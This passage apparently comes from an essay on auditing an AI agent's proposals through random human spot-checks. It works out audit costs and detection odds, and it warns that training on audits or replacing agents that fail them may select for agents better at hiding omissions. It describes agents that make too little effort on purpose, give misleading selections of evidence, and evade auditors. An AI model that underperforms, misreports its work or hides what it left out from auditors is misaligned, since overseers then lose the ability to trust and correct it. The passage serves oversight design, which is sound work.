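A human auditor can also pick a few proposals at random and investigate them thoroughly. The auditor reads the full trace, repeats the search and looks for evidence that the form did not require. For some proposals, the auditor can have someone else do the task from scratch. If that person quickly finds a much better solution, the agent may have made too little effort, though one such result could also be luck.

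Audits take a lot of time. A reviewer who handles twelve proposals a day sees 240 in 20 working days. Auditing one in 20 means twelve audits. At an hour each, they would take 30% of the 40 hours available to a reviewer who has two hours a day for review. If 20% of the proposals rest on misleading selections, there is a 93% chance that the audits include at least one such proposal. If only 5% do, the chance is 46%. The auditor must also recognise the problem, which is harder when the missing evidence isn't in the trace.

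The team should choose proposals for audit only after the agent has submitted them, so the agent can't prepare those more carefully. Training the agent on the audit results may make it more honest, or may only teach it what auditors look for. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern about training against bad behaviour in general, because such training may change what a model expects a grader to reward without changing its tendency to follow the grader. The team can keep some audits out of training and use them only to decide how far to trust the agent. But if it repeatedly replaces agents that fail those audits, it will gradually select for agents that pass them, including any that are merely better at hiding what they left out.
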